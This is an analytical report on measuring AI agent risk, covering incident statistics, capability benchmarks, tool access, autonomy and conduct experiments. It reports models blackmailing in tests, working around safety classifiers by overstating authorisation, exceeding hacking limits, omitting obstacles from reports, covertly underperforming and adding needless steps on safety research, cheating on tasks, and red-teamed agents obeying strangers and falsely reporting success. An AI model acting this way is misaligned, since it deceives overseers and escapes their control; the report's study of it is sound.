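| The largest losses, for a given amount of use | They level off or shrink | They keep growing |
| Who detects a failure, and when | The operator does, quickly | Outsiders do, or the operator does much later |
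| Where failures happen | Mostly in tests with safeguards off | In ordinary use, with safeguards on |

A fair comparison of harm per run gives each new model the same tools, permissions and tasks as the last. Otherwise the effects of wider access or a tighter sandbox may be mistaken for differences between the models. Errors and unsanctioned actions need separate counts, because both views expect better models to make fewer errors. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list a February 2026 paper that tries to measure the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it. Even a steep fall in harm per run would not settle the matter if operators then widened access.

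*Misreading a limit or knowingly crossing it.* Clearer instructions should help if an agent deletes the wrong files because its instructions were unclear, but better understanding will not help if it noted that a rule forbade the action and went ahead anyway. In that case, greater skill may make things worse. Investigators usually have to infer which happened from the agent's written reasoning, which may be incomplete. In the British tests, for example, the institute could not establish how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people.

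One way to tell the two views apart is to see whether the same class of failure recurs after a fix. The result depends heavily on how investigators define the class, and they should define it before they see what happens next. Suppose an agent finds a password in a settings file and uses it without permission, and engineers then remove the password. "Uses the password in that file" is too narrow a class, because the fix is certain to work, and "does something unwanted" is too broad, because no fix could prevent every case. "Uses a credential that nobody gave it" is a fairer test. If the agent next takes a token from another program's memory, that would support the growing-risk view, while a year of heavy use without any such case would support the quality-control view.

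The largest recorded loss caused by an AI agent can never go down, and it will tend to rise as use grows even if agents become no more dangerous, because ten times as many runs give ten times as many chances of an extreme loss. A more useful measure is the largest loss in equal amounts of similar work, such as every 10 million runs of agents that handle payments. A rise in that figure would suggest that individual failures are doing more damage.

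*Detection.* Knight Capital's software sent emails flagging its fault before any harm occurred, but the firm lost $460 million because nobody read them. Prompt detection helps only if someone acts on it. Ordinary controls are working when an operator's own monitor halts an agent within a minute, but not when a stranger finds the damage weeks later. In the second case, there may be other incidents that no one has found. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured that misbehaving agents have so far been "incompetent at hiding their traces", which let people see the problem while the harm was still small. Longer delays before discovery would undermine that reassurance.

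*Tests or ordinary use.* Developers often switch safeguards off in tests to learn what a model can do, so customers may learn little from a failure there about the product they use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses this distinction in its scale of warnings. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and isolated incidents in real use raise the warning to level 2. But a test on a computer with internet access can harm people who never agreed to take part. Kapoor and Narayanan now acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation in their 2025 essay.

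The results may well be mixed. Errors in ordinary use could become rarer with each new model while the worst losses grow, in which case each view would be right about part of the problem.

### How counts of incidents mislead

A count of incidents cannot show whether agents are becoming safer unless we also know how much agents are used. Suppose 100 harmful failures occur in a million runs one year, and 300 occur in 10 million runs the next. The number of failures has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 100 per million to 30. These figures support both the claim that engineers are improving agents and the claim that total damage is growing.

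The number of recorded incidents can rise just because a larger share gets reported. If that share goes from 1% one year to 10% the next, the count rises tenfold with no change in what agents do. News coverage also biases the count. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public register, draws on news reports, and that journalists choose which failures to cover.

Disclosures also come in bunches. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that raised the known total from "dozens" at OpenAI to at least tens of thousands across more than one company. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, calls for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. But the earlier figure had come out only days before, so the jump is much better evidence of how much companies had newly disclosed than of how fast agents were getting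 worse. A chart of incidents should date each one by when it happened, not by when the public heard of it.

The total also doesn't give a rate, which depends on the number of runs. Twenty thousand incidents would mean that one run in 50 went wrong if there were a million runs, but only one in 500,000 if there were 10 billion. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, so the rate of actual harm would be lower still.

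When a few losses are enormous, the average from a small sample can be far too low. If 999 in every 1,000 failures cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $100 million, the average failure costs about $101,000. But someone who studied 100 failures chosen at random would have about a nine in ten chance of missing the expensive kind and concluding that the average failure costs $1,000. That estimate would be about 100 times too low, even though the study recorded every cost correctly.

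A clean record can mislead in a similar way. Suppose agents complete a million independent runs without a serious loss. If the true chance of a serious loss in each run is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, or about *e*^(−1,000,000*p*). When *p* is 3 in a million, this is *e*^(−3), or about 5%. The clean record is therefore good evidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3 in a million, but it doesn't rule out a rate just below that.

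Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* runs without an event, the upper limit on its rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. The same rule gave the limit of 1 in 280 from 840 clean runs of office work. A rate of 3 in a million would still mean 3,000 serious losses over a billion runs. Bringing the upper limit down to three losses would take a billion clean runs.

The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But it assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs will resemble past ones. A million similar coding jobs by one model are weak evidence about a new model that handles payments. They are even weaker evidence about a fault that lies dormant in every copy, like the old function in Knight's software before one change set it off.

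## How fast capability and access are growing

People who think the risk is growing assume that agents are quickly gaining capability, access and autonomy. Researchers have often measured capability, and some results are only days old. There is less data on access and autonomy, and most of it stops in early 2026.

### The length of task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of capability is the *time horizon* from METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

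P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty by how long a person takes, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in only 20 minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023. GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, which METR called the upper end of what it could measure. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

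The estimated growth rate depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon would grow between four- and fivefold in a year at the old rate, and about sevenfold at the new one.

Growth has also sped up. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, soon after companies began training models to reason at length. METR later investigated progress inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better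 AI). Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted some of the main evidence.

Horizon estimates have become much less precise as models have improved. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. In June 2026, METR declined to endorse any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. The cheating is also informative, because finding an unintended way to pass a test takes some of the same skills as getting around a restriction.

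In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low success rate to measure by and that nobody knows the horizons at 95% or 99%. METR's curve allows a rough estimate. Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours at 80% success and 16 hours at 50%, which makes the curve's slope, b, equal to 1. On that curve, the model would complete 95% of tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A company that wants an agent to run its payroll needs a success rate near 99%, but 50% may be enough for a hacker, because a failed attempt often has little consequence and the agent can try again.

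Agents also do worse in real workplaces than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of agents. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Much of the rest probably arises because benchmark tasks, as Lee notes, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while a lot of real work is not.

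METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found a similar divide. When progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws, agents inside AI companies were completing projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Hacking draws on both sets of skills, because an agent can easily check whether it has broken in but not whether anyone has noticed.

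### Breaking into simulated networks

One of the two ways the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked hacking skill is a set of short tasks scored much like METR's. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. The estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt. AISI has since shown that a higher limit changes both how capable models look and how fast they seem to improve.

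The other method is the *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model must break into from start to finish. The first major success on an AISI range came in April 2026, when AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 and also solved Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. In December, two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they finished.

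| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Counting only complete solutions can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but completed an average of 16 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. If an attack needs 32 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish about 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it will finish about 52%. This calculation is only a guide, because real agents can retry a failed step. The jump in completed attacks still matters, because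 a network's owner suffers the full loss only when an attack succeeds.

The early ranges were also easier to attack than many real networks. AISI said they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy was meant to be harder. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

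Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network is split into three separate parts, its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and its computers have automated protection. AISI did not plant a route through it. The models started without login details and had to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

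Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore strong evidence of what these models can do inside an unguarded network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can get in or stay hidden. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. The models succeeded in all 12 runs, but at 95% confidence their true success rate could be as low as 78%.

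The models might have done even better with a person guiding them, which AISI did not test, or with larger budgets or better supporting software.

A second evaluator found a large but less complete improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite".

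Anyone may soon be able to download a model with these skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best downloadable models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If that lag holds, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which was out by September, would arrive in spring 2027. AISI measured a similar lag but warned that it might not hold for the latest jumps in skill.

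So far, greater skill has not visibly made ordinary people less secure. Epoch AI's polls with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But such polls would largely miss attacks on companies, and the second came before GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What agents are connected to

Stein's study of agent tools gives the broadest picture of access. It covers tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. Stein collected tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 on GitHub and Smithery, two sites where developers share MCP servers. He estimated use from download counts, which he had for 3,854 servers offering 42,498 tools, about a quarter of those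 he collected.

An automated classifier sorted the tools by what they do. Tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of use, so if total use also grew, the number of changes agents made grew even faster than that share.

Stein judged the stakes of each tool by matching it to the occupations it supports and looking those up in O\*NET, a US government database that rates the impact of each occupation's decisions from 0 to 100. He counted scores above 75 as high-stakes and those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes. The most downloaded high-stakes tools included one that executes financial trades, used mainly in Cyprus, and one that sends email and manages permissions in Google's office software, used worldwide.

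These scores describe a job, so they can be a poor guide to the damage a tool could do. A tool for editing office documents gets the same score whether an agent uses it to correct a typo or to overwrite the only copy of a contract. Editing files, the most common medium-stakes work, can therefore cause a serious loss.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A developer may download a tool and never let an agent call it, and an automated system may download the same tool every time it rebuilds a program. Stein could not see which downloaded tools agents called, or any tools that companies built privately. Public tools can still give early warning of features that AI companies later add to their own products. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its product and eight months before OpenAI did.

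Access may also expand faster because agents now help build the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026.

There is little data on how much agents control physical systems. Stein's category of tools that change things includes some that steer drones, but tools for software work account for most of the downloads. Cooling Tower tests whether a model can attack industrial controls, not whether companies let agents run them. None of these sources measures how often agents operate real machinery, so they are little help in judging how soon an agent's error could injure someone.

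### How many agents could run

The number of agents that can run at once depends on computer chips. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents, counting all AI chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

Capacity grew faster because running agents depends on a chip's memory and the speed at which it moves data, as well as its arithmetic. At each step, an agent adds a little text to a long record. Epoch modelled how many requests each chip could handle at once if every request added about 1,000 tokens to a stored record of 262,000. Nvidia's newest chips do especially well on this measure. The Russian technology site iXBT reports 4.6-fold growth in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов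 выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). When Epoch checked its model against a real system, the chip handled only about half the predicted load. That makes the absolute capacity doubtful, but it affects the growth rate only if the error differs between old and new chips. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because the next generation of Nvidia chips brings a much smaller improvement.

If agents' consequential actions also grew 4.6-fold in a year, the expected loss per action would have to fall by 78% to keep total losses level. But capacity is an upper limit on activity, because the same chips are also used to train models and run chatbots. Epoch estimates that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but this is also an upper bound and assumes the agents run on cheap models.

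Actual use is harder to measure, but for some people it is growing much faster than 4.6-fold a year. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. These researchers are far from typical users, since they work for the company that makes the agents. Personal agents for consumers, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, can use a person's email and payment accounts. Neither Stein's study nor Anthropic's usage data covers these agents, although their users may be less able than a programmer to spot an agent's mistake.

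### How much people leave to agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents, using data from Claude Code sessions and nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

The median Claude Code run lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped, and this barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were growing more willing to leave the agent alone, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, autonomy could keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving.

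People also approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Interrupting works well for an error that unfolds over several minutes, but it comes too late if the first bad command deletes a database.

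Among agents that customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Agents make up for some of this drop in supervision by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

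Of these tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so most such actions are probably harmless. Still, 0.8% of a billion actions is 8 million. The 0.8% figure may also be too low, because undoing an action often depends on things Anthropic could not see, such as whether someone kept a backup. Anthropic also looked at each call in isolation, so it would miss harm from a series of steps that are each easy to reverse.

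A Claude model made these classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying records. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. People may also have reviewed an agent's work later, where Anthropic could not see it, so the figures may understate how well agents were supervised.

The figures are also getting old. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Both studies predate August 2026, when approval by a second model became the default on most Claude Code plans. The share of sessions in which a person approves each step has probably fallen since then, but neither study can show by how much, or whether the automatic reviewer catches more mistakes than people did.

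## Controlled experiments on agents' reliability and conduct

In controlled experiments, researchers can repeat a job to see whether an agent does it the same way each time, and change one condition at a time to see, for example, what the agent would do under a clearer rule. Records of ordinary use show how much people leave to agents, but they can't show either of these things. Some experiments measure reliability (how dependably an agent does what its user asked), and others measure conduct (whether it stays within the limits people set).

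### Reliability and average accuracy

Two agents can have the same average accuracy but differ in how predictably they fail. For example, one agent that completes 80% of its tasks might always succeed at the same eight kinds of task out of ten and always fail at the other two, so its owner can give those two to a person. Another might succeed 80% of the time at every kind, so its owner never knows which task will go wrong.

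Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured aspects of reliability that an average score leaves out. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, are leading proponents of treating AI as a normal technology. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent tried each task five times.

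*Consistency* measures whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome. For each task, the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example above, the predictable agent scores 1 and the unpredictable one scores 0.36. The unpredictable agent has a 33% chance of doing a given task correctly five times in a row.

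*Robustness* is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. The researchers reworded every instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% under such a change scores 0.75.

*Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. An agent that states 80% confidence in every job and gets 80% of them right is well calibrated, but its owner cannot tell which jobs to check because its confidence is the same for all of them. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is high when an agent is more confident about its successes than its failures.

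Over 24 months, agents' overall reliability improved only a little, while their accuracy rose much faster. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Agents still often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Calibration, or how closely agents' confidence matched their success rate, improved noticeably. Discrimination, or how well their confidence separated successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

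The researchers scored rule-breaking separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster. On τ-bench, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breaches, and severe ones were rare. But each model did only 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each), far too few to measure a severe error that happens once in a thousand runs. By comparison, American aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

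These results give the quality-control view mixed support. Newer models follow customer-service rules better, as that view predicts, but greater skill has not made them much more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone. That matters more as people approve fewer of an agent's steps. The study used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

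### Random error and consistent error

An agent with a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again, while a muddled agent should go wrong differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this contrast to ask how more advanced AI will fail. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Suppose an agent should pay an invoice for $100, and the error is the average squared difference from $100:

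| What the agent pays | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| $90 or $110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $98 or $114, equally often | 36 | 64 | 100 |

All three agents have the same error, but the share due to variance, which the paper calls "error-incoherence", is 0% in the top row, 100% in the middle row and 64% in the bottom row.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, measuring what share of each model's error came from variance. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming jobs and questions about safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The errors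 of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This fits the quality-control view, since engineers have ways to reduce random error. Averaging the answers of ten attempts cuts the variance to a tenth. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Knight Capital's losses also showed that an accident can cost as much as a deliberate act.

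The split between bias and variance is less informative about rare, purposeful misconduct. Suppose an agent attacks an outside computer in 1% of runs. If an attack counts as 1 and no attack as 0, the error is 0.01, with bias² of 0.0001 and variance of 0.0099. Variance then makes up about 99% of the error, even if the agent pursued each attack methodically for hours. Consistent error also need not come from a wrong goal, because a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it.

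The experiments also used tasks with clear right answers, and the researchers did not think the training goals were badly specified. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could make up most of the error as models improve. They therefore suggest giving more weight to research on reward hacking, which caused some of the cheating on impossible tasks.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

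The best-known experiment on agents' conduct, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), tested whether models in a trusted role at a company would turn against it. When models had enough autonomy and faced an obstacle to their goals, they sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, they took actions that could have led to a death. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do such things.

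The main objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers supplied a goal, a threat to it and a harmful way to remove the threat. In the blackmail scenario, for instance, the model could threaten exposure to prevent something that was about to happen. Few real jobs give an agent such a clear-cut choice. The result shows that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often one would attempt it at work. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

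Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its report on tests of the model, describes less dramatic behaviour found by monitoring the model's use inside the company. To complete users' tasks, the model sometimes worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, occasionally by overstating what the user had authorised. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. These findings suggest that an obstacle during an ordinary task is a more realistic danger than a threat to the model itself, but they do not prove that Mythos 5.1 would refuse to blackmail anyone in the 2025 scenarios.

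### How often current models cross limits

The workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 outputs that Anthropic monitored, but one job can involve many outputs. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the workarounds were spread evenly, about 1% of jobs with 100 outputs would contain one. The figure also counts only the workarounds that the monitors caught, and it comes from use by staff, who may be more careful than ordinary users.

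To compare models, Anthropic uses an automated audit that places each one in simulated situations. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, an earlier and less capable model, though it ignored explicit limits less often than previous models. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in about 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). It tried to get round its instructions 85% less often than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico (*Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda*).

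The 85% cut came without any loss of skill and is some of the best evidence for the quality-control view. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse, and that the tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. However, Anthropic designed and ran the audit itself. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but only to see how much it might speed up AI research, and did not assess its alignment.

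A model can become less likely to exceed its user's instructions even as it becomes more likely to carry out harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of coding and computer use, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, so the two results may have a common cause. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so customers should see fewer harmful responses.

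Anthropic's overall estimate of risk has risen even as its models' audit scores have improved. In its card for Mythos 5.1, the company raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5, its best performer on the audit up to then.

Tests of OpenAI's models disagree even about which model behaves better:

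| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face intrusion: runs that went beyond the permitted target | 48%, without safeguards | None |
| AISI's simulated hacking jobs: runs that completed an attack on a third party | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks: serious warnings of misalignment | Baseline | About half as many |

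The results of OpenAI's intrusion test come from a Ukrainian news report, Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, and the other two rows come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. One possible reason for the disagreement is that OpenAI knew about the intrusion while preparing Astra and could work on that particular failure. AISI also counted only completed attacks, so a more skilled model would score worse even if it attempted no more of them.

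In AISI's test, Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its written reasoning and went beyond them anyway. The growing-risk view predicts this pattern, and a misunderstanding cannot easily explain it. No real system was at risk, because AISI simulated every tool. However, the attacks became much rarer after a simple change to the instructions, which told Astra that anything not on the list was off limits.

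Developers also have to balance obedience against persistence. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was worse at staying within its authority, although it was less likely to give up before finishing a job. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model would carry on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it remains hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within bounds. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to passages of OpenAI's system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This record does not look like the steep, steady fall in failures that the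 quality-control view predicts, though OpenAI did find GPT-6.1 Astra's problem in testing, before release.

### Unannounced poor work on safety research

In August 2026, some of OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did strangely poor work on safety projects. It added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher used it for several days to study sabotage by AI models and made little progress, then progressed quickly after switching to another model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the experiment that followed in detail in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

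OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like research on making AI safer and the other like research on making it more capable. It scored how much of each task the model completed against a hidden list of items. Astra completed about 10% of the items on the safety version and 16% on the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

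OpenAI then removed certain attempts to see what might account for the six-point gap:

| Attempts left in the comparison | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to hold back help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without any sign of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Ethical doubts therefore accompanied nearly all of the gap. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though this pattern does not prove that the doubts caused the gap. Some of the research sounds alarming out of context, such as training a model to avoid a monitor. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety work or hiding its abilities in order to influence its release, but the company could not rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

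The same behaviour occurred in real work at OpenAI, though rarely. In 0.25% of safety-related requests from staff, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without telling the user, compared with 0.11% for capabilities research. These rates omit cases where the model did not write its decision down, and most of the sessions that first raised suspicion contained no obvious decision. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

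OpenAI tried an ordinary remedy, an instruction to be careful, but the gap grew by half. Its engineers traced the gap to reinforcement learning, a stage of training during which it grew from almost nothing to six points. They also found a grading program that, in some tests, scored quiet underperformance higher than open refusal or full help, but they could not establish that this caused the gap.

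Marcus Williams, who discussed OpenAI's findings publicly, thinks the simplest explanation is that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them outright. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, sees the behavior as an unexpected failure that shows how little developers understand their models. Both could be right. No systems were damaged, but research on safeguards may take longer, or reach false conclusions, if the agents that do much of the work quietly do it badly. A researcher could easily mistake a low-effort attempt for proof that a method doesn't work.

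### Agents with live tools

Most of these experiments gave an agent one job and one user. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six agents that ran around the clock and dealt with several people and with each other. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, long-term memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. They could run any command and edit the files that held their own standing instructions.

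Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. The paper describes 11 cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information, damaged their own systems and got stuck in loops that wasted computing resources. Some passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a job when it had not.

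One agent had to keep a secret that was in its email, but it had no tool for deleting messages. It disabled its whole email program instead, which was disproportionate, and falsely reported success without properly checking that the secret was gone. A tool for deleting messages would have solved the immediate problem without improving the agent's judgement.

The paper also describes five attacks that failed. In one, an agent refused to help forge an email, and in another, agents warned each other about suspicious requests. These cases matter because a collection of only successful attacks can make agents look helpless.

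The study was exploratory and had no comparison group. Its 11 cases, chosen from two weeks of deliberate attacks, show that weaknesses exist but can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. The agents also had far more freedom than a prudent company would allow, and narrower permissions would have prevented some of the damage.

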